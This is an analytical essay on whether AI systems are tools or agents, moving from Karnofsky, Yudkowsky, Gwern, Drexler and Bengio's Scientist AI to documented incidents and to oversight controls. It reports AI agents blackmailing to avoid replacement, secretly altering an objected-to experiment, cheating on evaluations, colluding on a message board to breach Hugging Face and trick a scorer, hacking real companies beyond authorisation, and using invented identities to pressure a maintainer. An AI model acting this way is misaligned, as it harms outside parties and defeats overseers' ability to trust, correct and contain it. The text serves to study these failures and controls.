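| Goal-directedness | Aiming for the same state in many situations, despite disturbance | Minimal: treating it as aiming to predict text helps explain its behaviour | Clearer: it tries another route when a step fails |
| Autonomy | Acting without someone deliberately setting it off, and learning from the world | Absent: it waits for a prompt | Partial: a person or timer starts it, then the scaffold prompts it |
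| Efficacy | Affecting the world without a person in between | Absent: it only produces text | Considerable on computers, slight elsewhere |
| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over time | Limited, especially if nothing carries over between conversations | Enough for tasks that take a person many hours |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and reflecting on its own reasons | Unclear | Unclear |

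Dung takes a modest notion of goals from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: a system has a goal if attributing one to it helps people predict or understand what it does. Saying that a chess program wants to capture the queen helps explain a whole series of moves, but saying that a pocket calculator wants to get its sums right adds nothing, because it doesn't seek out any state. In principle, a system could score highly on all five dimensions without being conscious.

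Dung calls language models "mere tools" in a sense, and his account shows why this might be reassuring. A system that acts only when people prompt it cannot keep gathering resources on its own, and if it needs people to carry out its plans, they can stop helping when they notice something wrong. A scaffold weakens both protections, because it supplies the prompts and carries out the actions. Dung adds that even a system without autonomy or efficacy might do great harm by deceiving its users or helping some people harm others.

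Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) set a higher bar for agency in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, arguing that current AI systems lack genuine agency and autonomy, partly because they operate within the rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives. This seems to describe a satnav better than a language model, whose developers choose how to score its output and then discover what it has learned. But if they are right, that mainly matters for questions such as whether an AI system could deserve moral consideration, since a system without genuine agency can still cancel the wrong orders.

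### Karnofsky's proposal to build tools, and Yudkowsky's reply

If agents are riskier than tools, one solution is to build only tools. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 critique of the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He complained that its staff seemed to neglect the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI.

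Karnofsky, like Chilson, used Google Maps as his example of a tool. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. He described tools and agents as two-step programs that both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given a fixed set of data. A tool then explains its calculation to the user, while an agent carries out the action. He thought programmers could separate the two steps in almost all modern software and therefore choose which version to build. He concluded that a very general AI in "tool mode" could be extremely useful and far safer than an agent.

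He also wrote that describing such a program as "wanting" something is a category error. Andreessen used the same phrase 11 years later about AI in general, but Karnofsky applied it only to tools. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute built a vastly superhuman agent that it believed to be friendly and switched it on, even if 100 of the world's best experts had checked its design.

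Yudkowsky answered the same year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He argued that a tool of this kind would need most of the parts that make an agent hard to build. It must model the world, work out what the user wants, and search for a plan without being able to check every possible action. Even Google Maps, he wrote, doesn't check every route. The plan the tool finds will therefore depend partly on what its search method reaches easily.

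The tool must also explain its plan, which is hard. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A designer might make the tool choose explanations that people can understand, or ones that lead to good results. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is certain, the patient despairs and dies, and the disease is gone at no cost. The system only displays an answer. Yudkowsky concluded that telling a system only to make suggestions is "just more English", because the instruction doesn't specify what counts as a good suggestion, which is the hard part.

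Yudkowsky also doubted that tools are the natural form of software. Cars adjust their fuel mix without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that people notice the programs that ask for their approval because they deal with those directly.

Karnofsky's separation between producing a plan and carrying it out exists in today's products, where it depends on the scaffold, the software around the model. The same model can display a plan in a chat window or, with a different scaffold, carry it out. But because the separation lies outside the model, it doesn't guarantee anything about how the model arrives at its plan. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool's answers to be deceptive, because it would have no overall aim that deception could serve. Training a model to win approval gives it something close to such an aim, as in the experiment where feedback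 made a model better at convincing people but no more accurate.

### Why companies turn tools into agents

Developers can choose whether a system displays a plan or executes it, and the independent researcher Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push them towards agents. The "want" in the title is figurative, since the pressure he describes comes mostly from customers and rivals.

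His economic argument is that people are slow. He uses Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for how much a whole process gains when one part of it speeds up. If people account for a share *h* of the time and the machine's part becomes *s* times faster, the overall gain is:

Speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Suppose a company handles refund requests with software that takes 30 seconds to draft each decision and an employee who takes 30 seconds to approve it. If the software becomes 100 times faster, each case takes 30.3 seconds instead of 60, which is only about twice as fast. Without the employee, each case takes 0.3 seconds, which is 200 times faster than the original process. A company that keeps the employee will have trouble competing on speed with one that doesn't.

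Karnofsky's safeguard depends on somebody reading the plan before acting on it, but people in the loop may also stop adding much. When humans first played chess with computer help, they improved the team's results. By around 2007, Gwern writes, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square. He adds that a person who approves a machine's suggestions all day may lose the skill needed to catch a bad one.

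Gwern also argues that agents will be better at thinking as well as at acting. An agent can always behave like a tool by only answering, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool and sometimes better. A system that can choose which data to learn from, look things up or run an experiment will often learn faster than one that takes whatever people give it. One objection is that language models get much of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text, with training by reward added afterwards. The most expensive part of an agent could therefore remain a predictor, but companies could still build the rest of the agent around it.

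Some pressure to turn tools into agents comes from users who aren't competing with anyone. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a systems administrator explained that he first writes a program that answers a question, then, once it does so reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible. He said he had learned to do this safely only through many errors. *Tools want to become agents* describes the same progression more theoretically. If someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan within their resources, one of those resources is the tool itself, so the best plan may well be to put it in charge.

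In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), Tobias Sytsma of the research organisation RAND simulated the economy to 2045 in a "Tool World", where AI only helps people to work, and an "Agent World", where it can replace them. On average, the Agent World economy grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster and ended up about 3.6 times larger. Extreme simulations pull those averages up. At the median gap of 2.6 points, the Agent World economy would be roughly two thirds larger after 20 years.

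The result follows largely from the set-up. Sytsma defines Tool World as depending on the number of available people, and he assumes that developers have solved the safety problems in Agent World. His figures are therefore poor evidence that agents are worth the risk. But they do suggest that anyone who wants companies to stay with tools is asking them to give up much expected income.

Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the change. Karnofsky thought that someone who released a powerful agent to get ahead would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. His plan to build tools therefore needs rules about who may build agents.

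### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a compromise in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to arrive as "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of services that each do a limited task and then stop. One might translate contracts and another design circuits, while others develop new services. Together, the services could do whatever a superintelligent agent could, but no single system would need broad aims of its own. Unlike Karnofsky's tools, these services may act, as long as each has a limited job.

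Drexler did not claim that this made agents harmless. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". The same post warns that people who learn to build well-behaved AI from tools could probably use the same methods to build misaligned agents.

Products in 2026 partly match Drexler's picture, since most agents get a limited job and stop when it is done. But companies use the same few general models for very different jobs, so the limits come from the scaffold and the instructions. A general model assigned to design circuits might be able to break into a company's servers if it got out of its environment, while a service that knew only circuits could not.

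### Scientist AI

The most developed current proposal is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They want to build a system that understands the world and makes predictions about it without pursuing any goals. It could help human researchers directly or act as a guardrail on agents that other people build. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the system. LawZero had $30 million in funding and a team of over a dozen, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

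Bengio and Chilson both think a system can predict without steering. Chilson thinks language models already do this. Bengio thinks current training mixes prediction with steering, because it teaches a model first to imitate people, who have drives of their own, and then to win approval. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), his team calls the result "implicit agency", meaning goal-seeking that nobody asked for and that may not show in the system's answers.

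LawZero's design tries to remove both sources. To avoid imitation, developers label the training text so that the system learns to distinguish "someone claimed that X is true" from "X is true". A forum post boasting about cheating a customer then becomes evidence about what people write rather than an example to follow.

To avoid approval-seeking, the training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance. Suppose a trusted AI publishes a forecast that a bank has a 90% chance of failing. Customers may rush to withdraw their money, and the bank may fail because of the forecast. If training rewarded forecasts that came true after publication, the system could learn to make self-fulfilling predictions. LawZero's method instead rewards it only for how well its hypotheses explain the evidence.

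Bengio and colleagues set out the formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026). Their Predictor learns to approximate the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by applying Bayes' rule to the labelled data. They argue that serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers, and that training doesn't push the Predictor toward this, so under stated conditions the chance of producing a dangerous system is extremely small. In 2012 Yudkowsky asked people who proposed tools to replace their English descriptions with mathematics, and their argument comes much closer to doing so than Karnofsky's two steps did.

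A mathematical argument cannot show that real training will meet its conditions, or that a system built this way will predict as well as the models companies already sell. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably also question whether a system can become extremely good at prediction without steering its own research. LawZero's answer is to have separate code, which people can audit, handle the wider system's searches and use of other programs. A guardrail withholds any answer it rates as too risky.

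Scientist AI may still become part of an agent, since Bengio and colleagues write that their guarantees cover agency arising within the Predictor and do not rule out using it in an agentic system. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes to install a software update. The Predictor would first estimate the likely consequences. If it estimated the chance of a serious failure at 3% and the operator's limit were 1%, the system could block the update or refer it to a person. The operator would choose the limit, and a careless operator could set it at 20%.

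A guardrail must also understand the agent's plans well enough to judge them. Bengio says it must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so LawZero would need to train it at the same scale as the most advanced models, which a small nonprofit cannot easily afford. He hopes a demonstration will persuade governments, donors or AI companies to pay. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), by January 2026 he had become much more confident that developers could build AI without hidden goals, but he acknowledged that most leading companies were still betting on autonomous agents. He has since told CBS News that companies and governments should stop developing ever more capable systems.

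Bengio's proposal treats being a tool as something developers must achieve, with a special training method, a list of conditions and a large budget. A hammer needs none of this to keep it from pursuing goals. A defender of the tool view can fairly reply that engineers also work hard to make brakes reliable, and that a tool is still a tool if it was difficult to make. But then "AI is a tool" is true only of systems whose makers have succeeded in making them tools, so it can't serve as a premise about AI in general. It is least accurate for products that companies deliberately build and sell as agents.

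## Experiments and incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions

Since 2025, AI companies and outside evaluators have published much evidence on whether agents stay within their instructions. METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from the big AI companies acted against their users' wishes, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

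Defenders of the tool view have factual replies to most of these cases. Nearly all the best-documented ones happened in tests, and the testers had often switched off safeguards, made mistakes in the set-up or asked the agents to hack something. These facts explain some cases better than others.

### Blackmail in a simulated office

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of how AI agents behave when they face an ethical dilemma at work. Willison's blog post about the study, also titled *Agentic Misalignment*, describes its most famous scenario, in which an agent could read emails implying that it would soon be taken offline and replaced, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic tested 16 models, and those from several developers sometimes threatened to reveal the affair, although nobody in the scenario had asked for blackmail. Claude Opus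 4, one of Anthropic's models, did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

A defender of the tool view can say that the researchers set up a scenario like the opening of a thriller and the software continued the story. Anthropic's researchers largely agree. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that almost all of Claude 4's training in good conduct had consisted of chat conversations, in which the model only talks. They think that when the model was given an email account and faced a dilemma, it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AI. In a related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training on invented stories about well-behaved AI reduced the misbehaviour, although the stories were not about blackmail.

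Engineering also reduced the problem, and no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a small outside re-run of two of the scenarios on newer models from several companies. The models refused to leak company files to a competitor. In the blackmail scenario, even the answers cut off by the length limit were heading toward refusal. The paper still recommends harder and less public scenarios.

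The thriller explanation accounts for why the agent sent the threats, but an agent that continues a thriller from a real email account would send real threats. Correcting the behavior also took more than an instruction. Anthropic's researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, but this cut the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included scenarios like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training. A low rate of misbehavior on a known test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations.

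Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one simulation, an agent at an AI company has to run an experiment that it had earlier objected to, according to the files it reads. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and openly interfered in eight more. Ten of the 12 models tested never interfered secretly in 200 runs, though most of them sometimes interfered openly.

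Lynch and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a ranking. They searched for failures and adjusted the scenario against a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only 20 runs, the true rate of secret interference could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its runs that the situation might be a test. Still, the researchers supplied only the objection and the opportunity, and the plan to hide what the model had done came from the model.

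### A model that cheated on its exam

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR used its usual set of over 100 software tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depends heavily on how it scores such runs.

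| How METR scores a cheating run | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

As a simplified example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at 20-hour tasks, solving three honestly, cheating on four and failing three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if METR excludes the four runs with cheating. The estimated time horizon would therefore be below, above or exactly 20 hours, respectively. METR does not consider any of its three real figures a robust measurement.

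Any program that searches for a high score will find the flaws in a badly designed test, and the testers can fix them. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Both points support the tool view, and exploiting a bug in a coding test harms nobody.

The imaginary agent that cancelled a shop's late orders at least did what its owner had literally said, but some of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating broke rules that were part of the task. If a tool does what people direct, it should follow their words even when it misses their meaning, and this model sometimes followed neither.

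OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 also began with agents trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must find a weakness in a piece of software and use that weakness to retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and some tasks may have no known solution.

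On 8 July, an agent that had judged its task impossible set up a message board. Within hours, more than 50 agents had posted on it, and they soon found a way to obtain flags without solving the tasks. During the week that METR studied with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The most common reason they gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to trick it.

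Much of this effort was based on a mistake. Agents had concluded from a public description of ExploitGym that the scorer would reject a flag they had obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's version had no such check. Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the correct flag, without improving their scores.

Several facts about this incident support the tool view. OpenAI had asked for hacking, and the agents had no good way out of an impossible task. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. OpenAI had also left off many of the safeguards it applies to its products. When it tested how readily a model would attack its infrastructure, adding ChatGPT's instructions and scaffold could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. This is OpenAI's own figure, from a test it built after the incident, but it suggests that people had effective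 controls and did not use them.

OpenAI also missed and failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. A team inside the company had noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing without understanding what the agents had been doing. OpenAI says its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

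These failures explain how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them, but they don't explain as well what the agents did next. In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the AI "didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis, said the agent was mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's account the following month makes it hard to maintain that the AI didn't know it was hacking. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued with "Yet goal solution." Another agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when a different agent posted that it had permission, though no person had given any.

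Other agents refused to take part. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and said "We won't", and some took steps to stop the transfer of private data. They had the same kind of task and the same lack of safeguards as the agents that joined in, so the set-up made the attack possible but not inevitable. OpenAI also found agents that had stopped working on their own tasks and were instead gathering access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

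METR's findings have limits. According to its full report, three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They looked almost entirely at the week of 7 to 13 July and did not assess the company's safeguards. They found that agents often tried to fool the scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its defences, and in September 2026 it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Delaying a product costs a company money, so these decisions suggest that OpenAI took the problem seriously. They are weaker evidence of how the agents behave, since a car maker would also hold back a model if it doubted the brakes.

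### Anthropic's explanation and its retraction

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its own models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude got into the systems of three real organisations across six of these runs. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that built the tests.

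Three models were involved, and they behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target. It broke in and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
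- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, concluded that the company was real and stopped.

Anthropic said in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told that everything around them was simulated, but not which systems were off limits. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* later summarized this view: "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it." If this account is complete, the people who set up the tests are at fault.

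In September Anthropic (2026) withdrew its claim about what the models had believed. It had based the claim on their written reasoning, in which they repeatedly said that the internet was simulated, and it now thought it should not have taken those statements at face value. By then it had also found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. That incident is strong evidence that the people who built the test were at fault.

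Anthropic's main method for the new analysis was still to read what the models had done and the reasons they gave. It also ran replays, in which researchers restarted a model from a saved point in the incident, changed something in the record and watched what the model did next. Replays don't depend on a model's account of itself, but Anthropic is less certain of their results because details of the set-up can affect them. If Mythos 5 had attacked real systems only because it thought they were simulated, evidence that they were real should have made it attack less often.

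| What the researchers changed for Mythos 5 | What happened in the replays |
|---|---|
| Added realistic signs that the target was real, just before it committed to publishing the package | It said the target might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but left the test environment about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| Added one line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet | It never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so |
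| Reminded it to touch only the systems named in the task | It stopped at once in 90% of runs if the reminder came last, and in 40% if the reminder came three steps earlier |

The first result is hard to explain as an honest mistake, because the model's stated doubts rose sharply while its actions stayed the same. The second supports the tool view, since a clear enough statement stopped the original plan. The third shows that a model can stop following an instruction after only three more steps of its own work.

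In another test, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the real internet but rarely did so while pursuing the task.

The false-belief explanation fits Opus 4.7 better. That model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often in replays with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it carried on in most replays of the same incident.

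Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company found no case of a model breaking out to reach external resources in recent tests run inside its own isolation software. Models did use configuration mistakes, but this did not compromise outside systems. The outside connection in the July cases was therefore a human error with a known remedy, and closing the contractor's environment would have prevented the incidents.

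### Invented people in a British test

In one test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave the models internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

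In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. When the project's volunteer maintainer objected, the agent used invented online identities to press for approval, though it had no instruction to deceive anyone. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI accepts part of the blame, saying that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree, that it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and that it had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie that grants wishes in ways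 the wisher didn't want.

The faulty prompts don't fully explain this behavior, because agents sometimes acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. The missing rule about real people is an even weaker excuse. Employers don't usually have to tell new security testers not to invent colleagues, and AISI had assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need to be told either.

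AISI and Anthropic published further analysis on 23 October. Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models under similar conditions (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). This is the best evidence that the set-up was not the only cause, because the four models behaved very differently in much the same set-up. It also counts against the idea that current models in general behave like this.

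Warnings worked much better before the attack than during it. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reported that when Anthropic edited the model's notes before the attack to say that real people could be harmed, the share of replays in which it began the attack fell to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers raised this to just 5%, whereas a person using a tool expects to be able to change the instruction halfway through.

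AISI says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Lynch and colleagues mention a milder case from ordinary use. An autonomous agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

### Sorting the cases

Most of these cases are not misuse, because nobody wanted the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all asked agents to hack, but only inside an exercise.

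| Case | Who wanted the outcome | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a simulated office | Nobody in the scenario | Misalignment in a simulation |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating | Nobody | Misalignment, with no harm outside the test |
| Hugging Face | Nobody | Misalignment that careless containment let out |
| Opus 4.7 and the real company | Nobody | Close to an accident |
| Mythos 5's malicious package | Nobody | Misalignment, after an accident opened the connection |
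| The invented identities | Nobody | Misalignment in a test with few limits |

Nearly every row includes a human error, which someone could cite to call all of these incidents accidents. The companies should answer for the harm whatever the incidents are called. But an open internet connection and a model that uses it to attack strangers are separate faults with separate remedies. Closing the connection would have prevented Anthropic's incidents without changing how Mythos 5 weighed the evidence in front of it, which affects any later task that requires real access.

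The Opus 4.7 case is the hardest to classify. A human tester given an open-ended task, a company name and a working connection to a company of that name might have made the same mistake. Anthropic called the model's conduct reckless because a careful tester would have checked first.

Lynch and colleagues also distinguish agentic misalignment from "harmful compliance", in which a model carries out a harmful request. In one simulation, GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a failing company hide a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors. The founder intended the harm, so this is misuse. In another run of the same scenario, the model first helped him, then found stronger evidence of fraud and warned the investors after he had told it to stop.

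That last case fits none of the categories well. The model acted against its user's intent, but the user was dishonest, and misalignment in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense requires that nobody has ill intent. Many people would approve of the warning, but the founder had not delegated that decision, and an agent could ruin an honest business by misreading its accounts.

### What the record cannot show

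None of the evidence shows that an AI system has stable goals of its own. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents that agents had aims beyond the assigned task, coordinated with each other or tried to evade oversight. AISI attributes the behaviour it saw to persistence on a difficult task. The agents that drifted into gathering credentials for the group at Hugging Face come closest to an exception, but they were in contact with hundreds of others working on the test and may have picked up a subtask from the board.

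People who know the Hugging Face case well disagree about how much to read into it. One of the investigators called it "a major warning shot" in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI. A reader replied that the explanation might be simpler, and that a system trying very hard to complete a task may find it useful to communicate, hide information or influence whoever is grading it. The reader's account fits most of the record, but it offers limited comfort because a system can do serious damage by trying too hard.

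The record also doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. OpenAI shut its agents down, an automatic check removed Mythos 5's package, and a volunteer rejected the malicious code. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where people don't ask Claude to carry out cyberattacks and its usual safeguards are on. But AISI wrote that, in its own case, the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow.

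The published rates don't show how common the problem is, or how often a particular company's billing agent would do something unauthorised. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but most of those runs probably never presented a model with a real target. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic built that simulation to provoke the behaviour.

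Good behaviour in future tests will also be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If a later model showed far fewer problems, METR would have to ask whether the model had improved or had learned to avoid detection. Anthropic eliminated blackmail from its models' behaviour in tests, but acknowledges that its methods cannot yet rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action.

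One experiment could help distinguish the two readings. Evaluators would give agents impossible tasks, say plainly which systems are real and off limits, and offer a way to give up without penalty. They would leave the product safeguards off, so that the result reflected the model, and block every outgoing action just before it took effect. If bad set-ups caused the earlier incidents, attacks should almost disappear. If agents still attacked in 5% of runs, testers' mistakes would no longer be an adequate explanation.

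Evidence of stable goals would require a further test, in which evaluators tell an agent, in a way it can verify, that it has already passed. If the agent then stops, it was probably after the score. If it keeps collecting passwords, and does the same in later sessions with unrelated tasks, it is pursuing something that no task gave it. The Hugging Face agents kept going after they had their flags, but they thought the scorer required more, so their persistence is consistent with either explanation.

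## The tool view as a forecast that people will keep control

Some people who call AI a tool predict that people will notice when AI systems misbehave, limit the damage and stay in charge. They never claimed that the systems always do what people want, so an agent that breaks into a stranger's servers doesn't refute them. Narayanan and Kapoor give the most developed version of this forecast in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The forecast rests on claims about how organisations adopt technology, so evidence can count against it.

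Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. The worry is that more capable systems will gain more power and people will then lose control of them. On their account, people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from gaining much power.

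### Controls that would also work on people

Narayanan and Kapoor think that discussions of control dwell on two extremes. One is alignment, which leaves safety decisions to the AI system itself. The other is having a person approve every action, and they expect this to fail for much the same reasons as Gwern does: either the person becomes a rubber stamp, or a less safe competitor wins. They prefer methods that engineers already use elsewhere:

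- Auditing assesses, before release and at intervals afterwards, whether a system does what it is for.
- Monitoring follows a system as it runs and calls in a person when its behaviour departs from what they expected.
- Fail-safes make a malfunctioning system fall back to a safe state, and circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a set limit.
- Least privilege gives each person or program only the access that its task requires.

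Any of these controls could have helped the owner of the online shop whose agent cancelled 50 late orders. An auditor would have compared the orders with the deliveries. A monitor would have flagged 50 cancellations in one morning, and a circuit breaker might have stopped the agent after five. Under least privilege, the agent could not have cancelled any orders. None of them requires anyone to understand why the agent preferred cancelling, which is a great advantage while researchers understand so little about what goes on inside models.

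Controls such as audits and restricted access don't require AI to be a tool. Companies audit their accounts partly because employees sometimes steal, and they restrict access to payroll records because employees might look at them out of curiosity. The same controls would make sense for an AI agent that had desires and grudges of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does require institutions that set sensible limits, keep to them under commercial pressure and respond to alarms. If those institutions do their job, AI will remain something that people use and direct, so "tool" describes the result they expect, not a reason for expecting it.

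Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will do much to keep AI under human control, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo has a reputation for caution and leads the industry. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell a self-driving unit known for its lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor believe the companies' approach to safety helped cause these results. That is plausible, but four companies are a small sample, and they concede that the outcome for the fourth, Tesla, remains unclear.

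Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a counterexample to their own argument. Companies competed to build more compelling feeds and arguably neglected safety, and the market didn't punish them for it. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that investigators can usually tell whether a vehicle's software caused a crash, whereas researchers still disagree about how feeds affect their users. An agent that cancels orders is like the car, because customers will complain within days. An agent that slowly skews a company's hiring is more like the feed, and the market may give little protection against it.

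### Small errands before large ones

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the fear of a paperclip maximiser with the example of a robot that breaks the law to fetch paperclips quickly. They expect its owner to switch it off and have it redesigned long before anyone puts it in charge of anything important. They argue that a system must prove reliable in minor tasks before an organisation trusts it with important ones, which they call "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology".

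This filter works well against literal-minded systems. Suppose a robot breaks a law on 5% of its errands, and its owner supervises the first 100. The chance that it completes all of them without an offence is about 0.6% (0.95^100), so very few such robots would reach a consequential job.

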